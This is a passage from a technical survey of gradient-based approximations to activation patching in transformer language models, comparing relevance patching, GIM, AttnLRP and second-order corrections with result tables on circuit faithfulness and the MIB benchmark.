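With $T=2$, the formula gives −1.74 for the first row of the normalization example, where the true effect is −1.70. It takes the gradient at the midpoint of each step. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that the error then falls as $1/T^2$, compared with $1/T$ when the gradient is taken at the end of each step. Another variant moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other and records the gradients at the component along the way.

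### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. If the relevance of an activation is $R(n_i)=n_i\rho_i$, then $\rho_i$ is its relevance per unit of activation, and relevance patching uses

$$\hat c_{\mathrm{RelP}}(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\rho(n)$$

RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. Where the rules conserve relevance, the products of activation and coefficient sum to the metric. But RelP multiplies each coefficient by the difference in activation between two prompts, and these scores need not sum to the true change in the metric. Conservation can therefore help only by producing better coefficients.

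The paper lists a rule for every transformer operation but applies only some of them. In all eight models it holds the normalization scale constant, uses the ratio $\Phi(z)$ or $\sigma(z)$ at the activation function, and keeps for linear layers the plain proportional rule, which equals the ordinary gradient. In the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, which have gated MLPs, it also halves the gradient of the product. None of the experiments use the listed rule that holds attention weights constant.

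Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran all three kinds of patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs and computed the Pearson correlation of each approximation with activation patching. Their results, with attribution patching abbreviated to AtP, were:

| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | RelP | Residual stream, AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
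| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

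For MLP outputs, the average correlation with the true effects rises from 0.48 with attribution patching to 0.93 with RelP. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates have no relation to the true effects, while RelP's track them closely. The improvement is much smaller for attention outputs, where attribution patching already does well on most models, and in GPT-2 Small RelP is slightly worse. Agreement is weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model.

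Some of the extreme figures may come from very few components, because a Pearson correlation depends heavily on outliers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that attribution patching does badly on the first MLP of GPT-2 Small, which acts as an extension of the embedding. For the residual stream, they cite Neel Nanda's explanation that large activations and LayerNorm make the linear approximation inaccurate. Nanda proposed attribution patching and is a co-author of the RelP paper.

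The RelP experiments did not remove rules one at a time. However, the five GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gated MLPs, and the attention rule was off, so in these models RelP differs from attribution patching only in its constant normalization scale and the slope it uses for the GELU. The gain on MLP outputs comes from these two changes, in unknown proportions. It did not require conservation in attention, where RelP uses the ordinary gradient through the weights and the softmax.

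### Circuits of features and neurons

A good approximation to single effects does not guarantee a good circuit. To test a circuit $C$, researchers replace every activation outside it with its average over a dataset and check how much of the model's performance remains:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{L(C)-L(\varnothing)}{L(M)-L(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged out. A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's metric. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, so a good circuit scores near 0.

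Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M from sparse-autoencoder features, which a second network learns so that only a few are active at a time. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and more faithful when the circuits were built from neurons instead.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method, developed concurrently, to single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. It changes one rule by holding attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. It also proves that relevance sums to the output only if the method halves the gradient of the gated product.

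With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. Integrated gradients needed larger circuits and ten backward passes, while RelP needed one. RelP also found smaller neuron circuits than integrated gradients when Arora and colleagues used zero as the baseline instead of a second prompt, the setting where its scores conserve the metric.

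They then traced how Llama answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons for this question. They selected 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state for most of their 50 questions. These interventions confirm that the neurons affect the answers, but can't reveal neurons that RelP missed, such as those that act only by changing where a head attends.

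Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) trace how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. Like CP-LRP, they hold attention weights and normalization scales constant, so they have the same limits.

### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Holding attention weights constant discards the softmax, and the ordinary gradient can make it nearly invisible. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, trace this to redundancy between positions. (Joakim Edin also led the work on normalizing deletion scores.) Write $s_j$ for the attention weights, $a_j$ for the matching scores and $g_j$ for the derivative of the output with respect to weight $j$. Then

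$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

where $z$ is the logit. If all the positions with sizeable weights carry similar information, the differences $g_j-g_k$ nearly vanish, and the gradient vanishes with them. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, because lowering one score moves its weight to another position with the same content.

Suppose an attention head has matching scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 0.991. Setting one of the first two scores to zero lowers the output by only 0.009, while setting both to zero lowers it by 0.324. Gradient-times-input assigns each of these scores a relevance of 0.018, or 0.036 together, which is about a ninth of the joint effect. AttnLRP's softmax rule uses the same derivative, so it has the same weakness. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the scores.

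Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), the method of Edin and colleagues, leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass. For the softmax, it divides the matching scores by a temperature of 2 and computes the derivative from the resulting flatter weights. In the example, these are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the same formula gives the first two scores a total of 0.24. The flattening also helps when the softmax is saturated. For scores of 6 and 0, it raises the attribution of the first from 0.015 to 0.27, which is closer to the 0.5 that the weight would lose if that score were set to zero. Edin and colleagues had a reason for this change, but they found it by trial rather than deriving it, and they chose the temperature on one model and two datasets.

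The other two changes are LRP rules under different names. GIM holds the normalization scale constant, as Ali and colleagues did, and halves the gradient of products, as in AttnLRP's uniform rule. At the activation function it keeps the ordinary derivative:

| Operation | RelP as tested in 2025 | RelP of Arora and colleagues | GIM | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU or SiLU | Ratio | Ratio | Tangent | Ratio |
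| Normalization scale | Constant | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Product in a gated MLP | Halved | Halved | Halved | Halved |
| Products in attention | Ordinary gradient | Weights constant | Halved | Halved |
| Softmax | Ordinary gradient | No relevance | Gradient of a flatter softmax | Ordinary gradient |

Halving, like the uniform rule, assumes a reference of zero, so it can be wrong when the reference is a second prompt. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the product $QK$ has $Q=4X$ and $K=5X$, and halving gives the exact change from $X=3$ to zero. But if the second prompt has $X=2$, the product falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100, while the gradient gives 120 and the halved gradient gives 60. Edin and colleagues make a separate objection that dividing by two is too coarse when a component feeds only the query or only the key.

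GIM's reason for holding the scale constant also conflicts with RelP's aim. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies LayerNorm as one source of self-repair, the compensation in the second row of the normalization example. GIM deliberately removes this compensation to estimate the combined effect of several changes. Activation patching changes one component and lets the network compensate, so an estimate that leaves compensation out should sometimes disagree with it. Edin and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes all interacting scores change at once.

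### An ablation of the rules

Edin and colleagues tested every combination of their three changes on token attribution instead of circuits, because it takes less compute. They replaced token embeddings with the embedding of a space, which they also used as the reference for the scores. The next table averages their published results over six datasets and four Llama and Qwen models with one to three billion parameters. It shows the relative drop in output when the most relevant tokens are replaced first, where higher is better, and when the least relevant are replaced first, where lower is better.

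| Changes to the gradient | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Constant scale | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Halved products | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Flatter softmax | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Constant scale, flatter softmax | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Halved products, flatter softmax | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Constant scale, halved products | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| All three (GIM) | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| AttnLRP | 0.70 | 0.37 |

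Keeping the normalization scale constant does not help on its own, and halving the relevance helps a little. Together they account for almost the whole improvement, probably because the two faults they correct partly mask each other. Ordinary normalization destroys most of the relevance that enters a block, which limits the harm from doubling inside the block. Once the scale is constant, the doubling compounds from layer to layer. Of all the ablations, this one supports conservation most directly, because each rule works well only when the other also preserves the total relevance.

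GIM without the flatter softmax differs from AttnLRP only in using the tangent of the SiLU instead of the ratio, and a space instead of zero as the reference. Their averages in the table are 0.69 and 0.70 on the first measure and 0.36 and 0.37 on the second. So the identity rule made no visible difference to token rankings in these gated models, unless the change of reference offset its effect. This result does not apply directly to MLP outputs in GPT-2, where the patches can be large and the function is a GELU.

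### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that tests circuit methods on four tasks and five models. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Each method scores the connections in a model, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the highest-scoring ones. Applying the faithfulness formula to each circuit gives a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CPR is the area under this curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so a lower CMD is better.

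The two measures reward different things. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can have a larger logit difference than the full model, which raises its CPR without limit and worsens its CMD. The table compares edge attribution patching (EAP), its integrated-gradient version that interpolates the input embeddings, and the two modified gradients. The first two columns average 11 combinations of model and task, and the last averages the five tasks on Llama 3.1 8B:

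| Method | CPR | CMD | CMD, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| EAP, integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| RelP | | | 0.08 |

GIM is clearly ahead on CPR and ties on CMD, and it needs one backward pass where integrated gradients needs several. Edin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two metrics to the signs of the scores, which CPR uses and CMD ignores. They argue that CMD unfairly penalizes methods that correctly find components with negative effects, which is a fair criticism of ranking by absolute value. But a CPR above 1 means that the circuits outperform the model they should explain, so a high CPR is better evidence that a method finds helpful components than that its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

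Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best attribution method on the benchmark, but its average CMD only matches that of plain EAP, even though they report the best of several RelP variants. On this measure, a conserving backward pass therefore brings no measurable gain for connections between whole heads and MLPs, whereas it brings a clear gain for single neurons.

Gradient rules aren't the only way to improve the search for circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition on the benchmark, methods that combined several approaches or filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well. In a separate test of hidden states, Edin and colleagues found that GIM did much better than the alternatives in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones.

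### Corrections that leave the gradient alone

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that rule changes of this kind are incomplete. They expand the metric to second order in the patch $\delta$:

$$L(n+\delta)-L(n)=\nabla L\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta+\text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes the curvature of the whole downstream network. In three models, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

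Zhang and Wang count GIM among the local fixes. However, the 750% figure comes from a test of a formula that uses one neuron's second derivative. GIM and RelP instead change the backward pass at every later normalization layer and product, where the error arises, according to the argument.

They compute the second-order term directly, using one more backward pass. In the first row of the normalization example, this changes the estimate from −1.09 to −2.26, which overshoots the true value of −1.70. Splitting the patch into two steps gives −1.90. Their multi-step version also splits the patch, and with five steps it cut the error on Llama 3.1 8B by as much as 82%. The ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate also indicates when the estimate is unreliable, as in the example, where the ratio is 1.08. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on a model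 of this size.

Exact measurements can also be an alternative to better rules for the components with the largest errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components account for 80% of attribution patching's error in GPT-2, and that a component's error on one set of prompts predicts its error on others. Activation patching on a few prompts can therefore correct the estimates for other prompts.

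*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measures how far the approximations hold. It replaced the whole internal state at a position and found that 90% of the effect remained with the attention weights frozen, which supports Arora and colleagues' shortcut. When the intervention changed only a learned direction within the state, its side effects ran largely through the attention weights. A weight of 0.01 becomes large if its matching score rises by about 4.6, and changing a learned direction can cause such a rise even where replacing the whole state does not.

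*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In one, $\pi_{0.5}$, attribution patching did not correlate significantly with activation patching (0.089). Attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for directional perturbations, where activation patching found a negative effect.
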